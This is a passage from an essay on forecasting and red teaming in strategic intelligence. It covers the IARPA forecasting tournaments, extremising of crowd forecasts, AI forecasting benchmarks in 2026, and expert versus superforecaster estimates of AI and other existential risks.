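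The documents that used the techniques discussed a broader range of outcomes than those that did not, which tended to assume that current trends would continue. This difference is partly true by definition, because the most common technique in the sample was writing alternative scenarios, which necessarily involves discussing more than one outcome. The reviewers did not examine whether the documents were accurate, and they presented the project as a pilot that could not settle whether the techniques work.

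One of the CIA assessments used a "Team A/Team B" exercise to present two views of a country's political future. Artner and colleagues thought the exercise avoided the bland compromises of some jointly written reports, but readers could not tell whether the two teams really disagreed or had only been told to. Nemeth's experiments suggest that whether disagreement is real affects how seriously people take an argument, and it certainly affects how much weight they should give to the fact that somebody made it.

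Artner and colleagues suggested that later reviews could measure accuracy on factual questions that agencies eventually answered, such as the properties of a secret foreign weapon. The Soviet missile records allowed such a check, but only after three decades. Artner and colleagues also recommended experiments comparing groups of analysts who use a technique with groups who don't. But when colleagues proposed testing ACH in 2010, Heuer answered that common sense was enough to show that it helped, and that he would be inclined to ignore any test that did not copy exactly how agencies used it.

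Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar at Brunel University, gives a better defence in an essay for Centrum Balticum, a Finnish think tank. He argues that the techniques are mainly meant to make reasoning clearer and easier to defend, and that critics who focus on accuracy misunderstand this. A military commander can see what the analysts assumed and how confident they are. Reviewers can later use the record to find where the reasoning went wrong, and this feedback may make analysts more accurate in the long run.

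Much of this is right, as the audit of the 1995 missile estimate showed. But Gustafson also says that the techniques reduce the risk of catastrophic misjudgement even if they improve accuracy only modestly. That is also a claim about accuracy and needs the same kind of evidence. The record is also less transparent than it looks if two analysts can write the same number in an ACH table and mean different things by it.

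The argument from transparency also depends on somebody keeping a record. Miller and Rosenblum (2017), who have used premortems in the US government, worry that the results might leak to the press or Congress and reduce support for a strategy. They also worry that participants might use the exercise to weaken or delay a plan. They have therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, "without a written record". Their reasons are understandable, but nobody can later check which of the dangers raised in those premortems were real.

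## The US intelligence forecasting tournaments

From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for world events in four annual tournaments. The sponsor was the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency that the US intelligence community set up partly because of its mistake about Iraqi weapons. Every judgement could be scored, unlike those made in premortems held without a written record. Five university-based groups competed to produce the most accurate forecasts, and the Good Judgment Project, which included the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, won. It also ran randomised experiments among its own forecasters, so it provides unusually good evidence about what improves forecasts. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) presents such contests as a way to settle whether political forecasting can be improved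 at all.

### Questions, forecasters and scoring

According to *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016), each year forecasters received 100 to 150 questions that intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security. One asked whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a given date, and another whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office in Italy before 2012.

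*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) covers the first two years, in which 199 questions closed. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and the longest for 418. The project began with 2,246 people, of whom 1,593 stated probabilities and 653 traded in prediction markets, where the price of a bet serves as the forecast. Entrants needed a bachelor's degree and took about two hours of tests. They earned $150 in the first year and $250 in the second, regardless of accuracy.

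The organisers used Brier's original 0-to-2 scale, on which answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. A forecast stood until the person changed it, and the score was an average over all the days a question was open, so people who ignored the news scored worse.

Forecasters chose which questions to answer, so the researchers compared each score with the average for the same question. This removed the advantage of picking easy questions, but forecasters could still gain by answering only questions about countries they knew well. Team members attempted fewer questions than people working alone, so a little of their measured advantage could come from choosing their questions better.

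### Training, teams and selection

In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of two 45-minute courses or to no training. The probability course taught people to look up comparable past cases, average several estimates and guard against overconfidence. The scenario course taught them to imagine more possible futures, question assumptions and make probabilities add up to 100 percent. Chang and colleagues designed the scenario course to resemble the training that intelligence analysts already received. Both courses improved accuracy, but the probability course improved it more.

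The scenario course was the closest the project came to testing structured analytic techniques. Its success is a little surprising, because Tetlock's earlier experiments had found that developing scenarios made experts' predictions worse. Perhaps the course succeeded because it taught that probabilities must add up to 100 percent, but nobody tested that lesson separately.

Chang and colleagues found that training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 percent over all four years. This is a good result for less than an hour of training, though they could not tell which lessons caused the improvement.

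The researchers also randomly assigned people to work alone or in online teams. In the second year, they put the 60 best performers, about the top 2 percent, into five elite teams of 12. These 60 people were the first superforecasters. The table gives average Brier scores from that year for questions that stayed open at least a month.

| Forecasters, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
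|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, probability training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Elite teams of superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Among people working alone, training cut forecasting error by 8 or 9 percent in each period. Among untrained people, working in a team cut it by 17 or 18 percent at first and by 38 percent in the last week. Training added much less for people already in teams. Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds* gives the teams' advantage as only about 10 percent. The size of the effect evidently depends on which forecasters and weeks one counts.

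In a question's first week, superforecasters were about as accurate as untrained individuals were in its last. If their first-year results had been luck, their scores would have fallen back towards the average. Even skilled people usually fall back somewhat, because anyone near the top of a long list has probably had some luck too. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that the superforecasters did not fall back in either of two consecutive years.

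That suggests the elite teams made good forecasters better, but the design can't separate this effect from selection. To do so, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some of the 60 to work alone. Superforecasters also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question on average, against 1.6 for members of ordinary teams.

Some people were better forecasters than others from the start. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015), by the project's researchers, analysed more than 150,000 forecasts by 743 people. Those who scored higher on cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness tended to forecast better, and good forecasters stayed good over time.

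### What criticism inside the teams contributed

Team members could challenge one another's reasons, and the project taught them to criticise constructively. This is the part of the tournament closest to red teaming. The objections were presumably sincere, because nobody had to play devil's advocate and everyone's own score depended on being right.

Team members did more than criticize one another's forecasts, so the effect of criticism is hard to isolate. They also shared news articles, encouraged one another, saw a team score, could learn what the others had forecast and had extra training in teamwork. In the first year, the researchers isolated one of these elements by showing some people who worked alone the distribution of other forecasters' estimates. This reduced error by less than 5 percent in each period among untrained people, and by 6 to 21 percent among those with probability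 training. Teams did better still, so something besides seeing other people's numbers was helping them.

Teams may have done better than individuals because their members shared news. In the first year, untrained teams beat untrained individuals by only 5 percent in a question's first week but by 29 percent in its last. Sharing articles should help most near the end, when events are deciding the answer, whereas criticizing someone's reasoning should help from the first day. The second year fits this explanation less well, because teams then had a sizeable lead from the start. Mellers and colleagues found that team members who wrote more comments were more accurate, but the correlation was weak (about 0.2), and it may only reflect that keen forecasters comment more.

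The tournament supports the claim that talking in teams improves forecasts, but not the narrower claim that criticism does. An experiment could test the narrower claim better by letting all the teams share news but allowing only some, chosen at random, to criticise forecasts.

### Why an average needs pushing towards 0 or 1

Each university group had to submit a single combined forecast. The Good Judgment Project's best algorithm gave forecasters different weights, discounted old forecasts, and then "extremised" the result by moving the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Mellers and colleagues credit such algorithms with reducing error beyond the gains from training, teams and selection.

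Extremising can help when forecasters hold different evidence, the case in which Friedman and Zeckhauser warned against simple averaging. Suppose three forecasters all start at 50 percent that a rival will test a missile by June, and each then learns one independent fact that the others don't know. If each fact is 7/3 times as likely when a test is coming as when it isn't, each forecaster moves to 70 percent, so their average is also 70 percent. But a person who knew all three facts would put the odds at $(7/3)^3$, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a probability of about 93 percent.

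A common formula for extremising a probability $f$ is

$$t = \frac{f^a}{f^a + (1-f)^a}$$

Setting $a = 1$ leaves the forecast at 70 percent, which is right if all three forecasters had read the same article, while $a = 3$ raises it to 93 percent, which is right if their evidence was entirely separate. Real crowds share some of their evidence, so researchers choose $a$ by checking past results. Teams that have already pooled their evidence should need a smaller $a$.

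Random error also pulls the average forecast towards the middle. If the evidence justifies 95 percent, a careless forecaster can be at most 5 points too high but up to 95 points too low.

Extremising is risky for the unlikely events that red teams worry about. With $a = 2.2$, a forecast of 10 percent becomes less than 1 percent. If a red team persuaded a few forecasters to take a remote danger seriously, and they raised the average forecast to 10 percent, the formula would almost erase their contribution.

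A prediction market combines opinions through trading rather than a formula, and its rules can affect its accuracy. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2016) describes a randomised comparison with more than 1,300 forecasters and 147 questions. A market in which a program always offered a price was more accurate than one in which traders had to find someone to trade with.

### Intelligence analysts' own records

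Professional analysts also do well when somebody scores them. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, examined 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent 94 percent of the time, and their Brier score was 0.074 on the modern 0-to-1 scale. Mandel and Barnes split this score into three parts:

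$$0.074 = 0.240 - 0.182 + 0.016$$

The first number is the score for giving every event the overall base rate as its probability. The analysts improved on it by 0.182 because they could tell events that would happen from those that would not. They lost 0.016 through imperfect calibration, mostly underconfidence.

The superforecasters' first-week score of 0.25, halved to about 0.125, is worse than the Canadians' 0.074, but the comparison is unfair because the Canadian analysts and their managers largely decided what to forecast. One of their forecasts gave a 10 percent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, which may not have been hard to predict. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, covers 3,622 forecasts, of which 2,013 used words that the researchers could translate into numbers. The reports' key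 judgements were just as accurate as their other forecasts, so easy, minor forecasts can't explain the good record, though key judgements can be easy too.

Vagueness was a bigger problem. About a fifth of the Canadian forecasts with numbers were too imprecise for the coders to say clearly whether the event had happened. Of the original forecasts, 16 percent had no number because analysts had used words such as "could" or "might". Treating those as 50 percent forecasts raised the Brier score only to 0.097, so leaving them out does not explain the good result. The finished reports omitted the numbers, so the officials who received them could not have scored the forecasts themselves.

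Mandel and Barnes also tried extremising, and an exponent of $a = 2.2$ worked best. The average gap between the stated probabilities and how often events happened fell from 12.7 points to 4.2. They chose the exponent using the same forecasts they tested it on, so the gain on new ones would probably be smaller. They warn other agencies not to copy the correction without studying their own records. This is wise, because individual forecasters in the US tournament were overconfident. When they gave 100 percent soon after a question opened, they were right only about 70 percent of the time.

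Researchers have also compared 41 reports by US intelligence analysts with a prediction market that the agencies ran on a classified network. The reports mostly expressed likelihoods in words, so five experienced analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied for 99 questions. The market was off by 30 percentage points on average, and the estimates drawn from the reports were off by 42.

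Before opening each report, the five readers had also recorded their own forecasts. These were about as accurate as the market's and correlated strongly with the probabilities the readers then found in the reports. The market's apparently clear win may therefore reflect the difficulty of getting a number out of prose more than the quality of the analysis. That difficulty is itself a serious fault. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their interpretations differed by 50 points or more, and a minister reading the same report would have had the same difficulty.

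### From three months to thirty years

A ministry planning for a new weapon or a new form of AI can use some of the tournaments' results directly, by asking forecasters about next year's test or budget, training them in under an hour, and averaging their answers. It is much more doubtful whether the results apply to the strategic judgement itself.

The first obstacle is time. Much of the tournaments' accuracy came from forecasters updating as the deadline approached, and the superforecasters' error fell by almost three-quarters between the first week and the last. An official who must order a defence eight years ahead can't wait for the last-week forecast, and even first-week forecasts usually covered only the next few months.

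Long waits also make it hard to find good forecasters. The project could identify its first superforecasters because 85 questions closed in the first year. If each had taken 20 years to resolve, the organisers would have had to pick people by their record on questions that resolved sooner and hope that the skill carried over. Even then, that skill may not give superforecasters an edge over specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 near-term questions related to long-term risks.

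Another difficulty is that forecasters can use base rates sensibly and still score badly on a question. One tournament question, opened in September 2011, asked whether there would be a lethal confrontation in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at about 20 percent, because such confrontations had occurred in about one in five four-month periods. They sensibly lowered the figure as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone.

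This one result doesn't show that the trained teams reasoned badly, since events with a 20 percent chance should happen a fifth of the time. The teams had a relevant history to consult, whereas someone forecasting the first use of a new kind of weapon has no past cases to count and may have to choose between several poor comparisons.

Testing forecasts of rare events also takes many questions. Suppose many independent events each have a 1 percent chance of happening, and one forecaster correctly says 1 percent while another says 3 percent. The second overstates the chance by a factor of three, which could matter greatly if the event is a catastrophe, but the expected difference in their Brier scores is only $0.02^2$, or 0.0004. It would take about 400 questions before the better forecaster's expected lead was twice its standard error. At the tournament's pace, that would take roughly three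 or four years, even if every question were about such events. For dangers that would take decades to appear, no feasible tournament could tell the two forecasters apart in time.

### AI forecasters in late 2026

By late 2026 the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on ordinary short-range questions, so forecasting such questions no longer requires a crowd of people. The comparisons between AI and human forecasters do have some weaknesses.

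In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster surveyed in February 2026 thought AI would beat their score by 2028, but AI drew level within five months.

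Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the tournament project, disputes the parity claim. In *Not So Fast*, it objects that the human forecasts date from 2024, so today's AI is being compared with a human score that hasn't been updated since. The institute acknowledges that its statistical adjustment for this gets less reliable over time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

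Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found a different weakness. Entrants see the current market price on questions taken from prediction platforms, which make up about half of the benchmark's question types. By August, none of 527 entrants, including the superforecasters, had clearly beaten that price. A system could therefore look very good on these questions by copying the price.

Metaculus, a forecasting platform, runs a more recent comparison between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, who all answer the same new questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* explains that the professionals have three days and can discuss each question, while the bots answer in the last 90 minutes without seeing the human forecasts. Each group then combines its own answers. This is stronger evidence than tests on questions that have already resolved, because the answers to those can leak into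 a model's research, as *AI Forecasting in 2026* warns.

In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals led the bots by 20 points per question. On a yes-or-no question, this is like the bots giving the actual outcome a 57 percent probability when the professionals gave it 70 percent. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by summer 2026 the lead was 0.26 points, equivalent to 69.8 percent against 70, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. The four best individual forecasters were still human, though in spring humans had taken nine of the top ten places. Combining the forecasts of all 274 bots gave a much worse result than combining those of the best ten.

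Bots have also done well in open competition. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reported in August that a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup and that AI systems held five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but the leaderboard was public, so others could check his report.

AI could make it much easier to combine forecasts with red teaming, because a system can produce hundreds of forecasts for each alternative that a red team proposes. But these forecasts must be conditional, and AI is weaker at those. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that experts in November 2026 still thought AI was worse at them than top superforecasters. He adds that both human and AI forecasters keep underestimating AI progress.

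A ministry may not be able to decide what to do from a conditional forecast, even an accurate one. For example, an AI system might correctly forecast that a rival is more likely to field a weapon if the ministry funds a countermeasure. This could be because the countermeasure would provoke the rival, or because ministers would fund it only if the rival's programme were already going well. In the second case, cancelling the countermeasure would not make the weapon less likely.

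## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and subject experts argued online about how likely humanity was to suffer a catastrophe, or to die out, by 2100. The institute paid for persuasive reasons as well as accuracy, hoping the two groups would learn from each other, but few people changed their minds. In 2025 it scored the forecasts that had come due and found that the most accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about 2100 than the rest.

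### Four months of argument

The tournament had 169 participants. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Its earlier *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses these numbers, but that can't be right, because a results table that Hadshar published with the institute shows that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

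The experts mostly studied AI, nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. They were volunteers rather than a random sample of their fields. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about human extinction.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, describes its four stages in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made their forecasts privately. They then joined teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and revised their forecasts after discussion. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that each included both groups. Finally, every team read what other teams had written and could revise once more. Everyone answered the main questions about catastrophe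 and extinction, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range questions.

The tournament's procedure was close to the combined one described earlier, in which forecasters commit to a number, hear a challenge and forecast again. The challengers sincerely disagreed, so nobody had to play devil's advocate. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful, and the winners received cash. Participants wrote more than five million words in total.

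### Paying for forecasts about 2100

For questions due by 2024 or 2030, the organisers set money aside and promised to pay the most accurate forecasters once the answers were known. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring. Each forecaster predicts the median answer of another group of good forecasters, and the organisers can score that prediction within days. If the other group is careful and well informed, the best way to predict its answer should be to work out the true one.

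The theory comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In their model, a forecaster cares both about being right and about winning a prize for matching the others. Leaving aside the cost of effort, her best answer $f$ is a weighted average:

$$f = \frac{\alpha\,E[\theta] + \pi\,E[m]}{\alpha + \pi}$$

$E[\theta]$ is her own best estimate of the truth, $E[m]$ is the average answer she expects from the others, and $\alpha$ and $\pi$ measure how much she cares about the truth and the prize. If she expects careful people to reach the same estimate as hers, $E[\theta]$ and $E[m]$ are equal and she reports what she believes. But if she thinks the chance of some disaster is 6 percent, expects the others to say 1 percent, and cares four times as much about the prize as about the truth, her best answer is 2 percent.

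Karger and colleagues acknowledge several such problems. Forecasters could all answer zero to save effort and match perfectly, although this wouldn't work if they knew that one of them was conscientious. Friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance. Forecasters also have a reason to leave out anything they know that the other group doesn't. The proposed remedy is large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10 percent chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams help less when the missing knowledge comes from years of work in a field, because nearly everyone in the other group may lack it.

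The 2021 paper also tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online. They forecast ten quantities, such as oil prices and Covid cases, just under four weeks ahead. The researchers randomly assigned them to compete for prizes for accuracy, to compete for prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters, or to enter a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the people who tried to match the superforecasters were as accurate as those rewarded for accuracy, and both groups beat the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of values each person thought possible, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the matching group.

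That is good evidence that reciprocal scoring motivates people when a question closes within a month and the panel has a record of answering such questions correctly. No panel has such a record for events in 2100. The two groups in the tournament also disagreed, so predicting the other group's answer was a very different task from finding the correct one.

The organisers partly avoided this problem by asking each person for three numbers: their own belief, the answer they expected from superforecasters and the answer they expected from experts. Participants could win money only for predicting the two groups' answers, but the published estimates are mostly their own beliefs. Hadshar describes the results on AI as the first "incentivized" public forecasts of their kind from superforecasters, but Karger says participants were not rewarded for their own beliefs. They therefore had no financial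 reason to distort those beliefs, but also no direct financial reason to think hard about them.

### The estimates

The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median probability for 2100. For risks from a particular cause, "experts" means specialists in that subject. The figures for pathogens use a lower threshold and come from *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts.

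| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Engineered pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 4% | 10% |
| Natural pathogen kills over 1% of humanity | 3.6% | 8% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes, such as asteroids | 0.004% | 0.004% |

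The experts and superforecasters agreed about asteroids and similar dangers, which have a long natural record. The experts were gloomier about others, and the groups disagreed most about dangers with no record. Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, almost twice their figure for AI, but thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

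The superforecasters' medians for the separate causes of extinction add up to only about half of their 1 percent median for extinction from any cause. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three people each give a 3 percent chance to a different cause and zero to the other two. The median for every cause is then zero, but the median total is 3 percent. A ministry that budgets for each danger using the separate medians could therefore prepare for less risk than the forecasters expect as a group.

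The groups disagreed less about what AI would be able to do than about its effects. The median date for an "advanced" AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046 among experts and 2060 among superforecasters. But experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2 or 3 percent.

After the tournament, the organisers asked people to assume that by 2070 cheap AI could replace human labour entirely. On that assumption, the experts put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent. So most of the disagreement was about what would follow from such AI, including whether people could control it and whether governments would regulate it.

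All of these numbers may depend heavily on how the organisers asked for them. In a separate survey, members of the public first gave a median 2 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The researchers then showed the same people the odds of some rare events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. The drop suggests that many people who say "2 percent" mean only "unlikely", though the lower figure isn't necessarily right, since some people simply chose the smallest number on the list.

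As of the 2024 interview, nobody had repeated this test with experts or superforecasters. Both groups should be harder to sway, because many experts already had a considered view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate by a factor of 600.

### Why so few people changed their minds

In their first, private forecasts, the AI experts gave a 6 percent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters gave 0.5 percent. By the end of the tournament, these forecasts had fallen to 3 and 0.38 percent. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' forecast was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm, and by that measure the groups remained far apart.

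It is also unclear how much of the fall came from persuasion. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the final median may partly reflect who stayed. Karger thinks the people who left would not have changed their views much, and suggests that news about AI safety during those months may have had some influence.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group changed the other's estimates much. They find this puzzling if the participants were weighing evidence as Bayes' rule recommends. Two careful people who start from the same assumptions should move closer when they learn each other's estimates, because each estimate may reflect something the other person knows. They prefer the explanation that participants looked for evidence to support what they already believed,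 and did so more freely when no result would soon prove them wrong. As support, they note that the participants most worried about AI were extreme in their long-range forecasts but not in their short-range ones, and overestimated how worried other people were.

The contrast between long-range and short-range forecasts is weak evidence of bias. An honest person who expected AI to improve at an ordinary pace for ten years and become dangerous only later would give the same answers. The participants' misjudgement of one another's views is stronger evidence, because they had spent months reading one another's arguments.

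Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one recalled working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the details had faded. Another wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements in depth. Karger, who followed the discussions, says some were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". In one kind of exchange, an expert cited the probabilities in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence.

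A better format might have helped a little, but probably not much. When the same institute later gave a smaller group far more time to discuss only AI, the two sides still barely changed their views.

The disagreement may also have been about more than AI. People who gave high estimates for AI tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and pandemics too. Perhaps they thought societies were generally bad at coping with shocks, in which case an argument about computer chips or training methods would not have addressed the main reason for their worry. Karger mentions another possibility, that they expected advances in AI to make the other dangers worse.

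Even if the groups had converged, that would not have shown that their forecasts had improved. The organisers could have checked for improvement by comparing the accuracy of people's answers to the short-range questions before and after the debate. But too few people answered those questions at both points to show whether four months of sincere challenge made anyone more accurate, which Karger calls a flaw in the design.

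### The first 38 results

By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, a total that appears to count each deadline separately. It summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The next table shows the probability each group gave to the actual results on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils.

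| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four. The same improvements in language models lay behind all these results, so they were far from independent. If they amount to a single piece of evidence, and each group is treated as a single forecaster, Bayes' rule favours the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by only between 2 and 4 to 1. If the results had been independent, the odds would be about 65 to 1.

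A Brier score would obscure most of this difference. On the olympiad question, the superforecasters score about 0.95 and the experts about 0.84, so both look wrong. But an official who had to prepare for a surprise would have treated the experts' one in twelve chance quite differently from the superforecasters' one in forty-three.

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, and here the experts did worse. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram. The superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

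In both fields, the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. The experts were more accurate on AI, where progress was fast, and less accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture, where it was slow. Perhaps specialists generally expect fast progress in their own field. If so, their better result on AI is weaker evidence of insight than it seems, because they would have predicted fast progress whether or not it was likely.

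Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Both did much better than educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked in about the bottom 3 percent of participants.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple rules: predicting no change, and predicting that the recent trend would continue. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, enough to slightly beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

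The median helps because one person's overestimate offsets another's underestimate, but it can't correct an error that most people share, as happened with AI. The no-change rule scores well over many questions, but it will miss every breakthrough, and strategic forecasts are often needed to warn of one.

### Choosing whom to trust

The tournament's organisers hoped that early results would help people decide whose forecasts for 2100 to believe, but the results so far have not done so. The institute sorted participants into four groups by their accuracy on the resolved questions and compared the groups' estimates of long-run risk. For every danger, the correlation between accuracy and estimated risk was close to zero.

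One reason is that participants who disagreed about 2100 mostly agreed about 2024. Karger found little difference between the short-range forecasts of the third of participants most worried about AI and those of the third least worried. If one side gives an event a 25 percent chance, the other gives it 22 percent, and the event happens, someone who had trusted both equally should then favour the first side by only 53 percent to 47. Karger compares the problem to telling a flat line from an exponential curve near its start, where the two look much the same.

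The early questions also tested different knowledge from that needed to forecast extinction. Forecasting a benchmark score requires judging how quickly AI is improving, whereas forecasting extinction requires judging whether people will be able to control very capable systems and whether governments will act in time. Someone could forecast the benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about control and government action. Since the 38 questions also covered hydrogen, weapons and other subjects, a person's overall score may depend little on what they know about AI.

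Reciprocal scores don't solve the problem either. People who were better at predicting others' answers gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.09 percent, compared with 0.38 percent for all superforecasters. The figures for AI experts were 0.24 and 3 percent, though their top fifth was only five people. Hadshar suggests that these low estimates might deserve more weight, but also gives a good reason to doubt this. Superforecasters were no better than experts at predicting experts' answers. They scored higher only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, who form a fairly small community and often discuss forecasts together. Anyone who closely matched the superforecasters on AI progress would also have shared their 2.3 percent forecast for the olympiad.

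Karger advises trying both groups' forecasts to see whether the decision changes. Clancy did this when asking whether speeding up science does more good than harm, given that it may also help people make deadlier viruses. Leaving out extinction, the benefits outweigh the harms on either group's forecasts. Including it makes the answer depend on which group one believes, because the experts' forecasts imply an annual extinction risk 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, a person who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want faster science. A person who accepts the superforecasters' figures would have to value the future enormously more to reach the same conclusion. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

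Some decisions depend less on which estimate is right. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, among the dangers, both groups gave the largest share to AI. A funder with a small sum to spend could therefore have favoured AI without settling whether the risk was 0.38 or 3 percent.

The participants made their last forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and AI systems have since far surpassed the tests they considered. By late 2026 the best systems matched superforecasters at short-range forecasting, the superforecasters' speciality.

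This progress should raise estimates of risk, even by the sceptics' own reasoning. The superforecasters who answered the follow-up survey put the chance of extinction caused by AI by 2100 at 0.225 percent, but they put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1 percent if AI could fully replace human labour by 2070. Any of them who now think such AI is nearly certain by 2070 should probably be closer to 1 percent, though the two questions are not exactly parallel. The same reasoning would raise the experts' estimate from 2 percent to 6, so the gap between the two groups would remain.

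The next large set of questions will be resolved in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent. If he has affirmed it, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

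## The 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI risk

Some participants in the 2022 tournament blamed its format for the lack of agreement. In April and May 2023 the same institute tried again with 22 people, who spent eight weeks on AI risk alone. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) report that by the end the two sides could explain each other's arguments but had barely changed their forecasts.

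The project was an adversarial collaboration, which Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, describe as opposing scientists jointly designing decisive tests. Each side shows that it can state the other's view fairly, and both agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Because human extinction can't be studied by experiment, the participants looked for cruxes, mostly questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. Tetlock and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, propose a similar arrangement, in which rival schools of thought stake their reputations on predictions of this kind.

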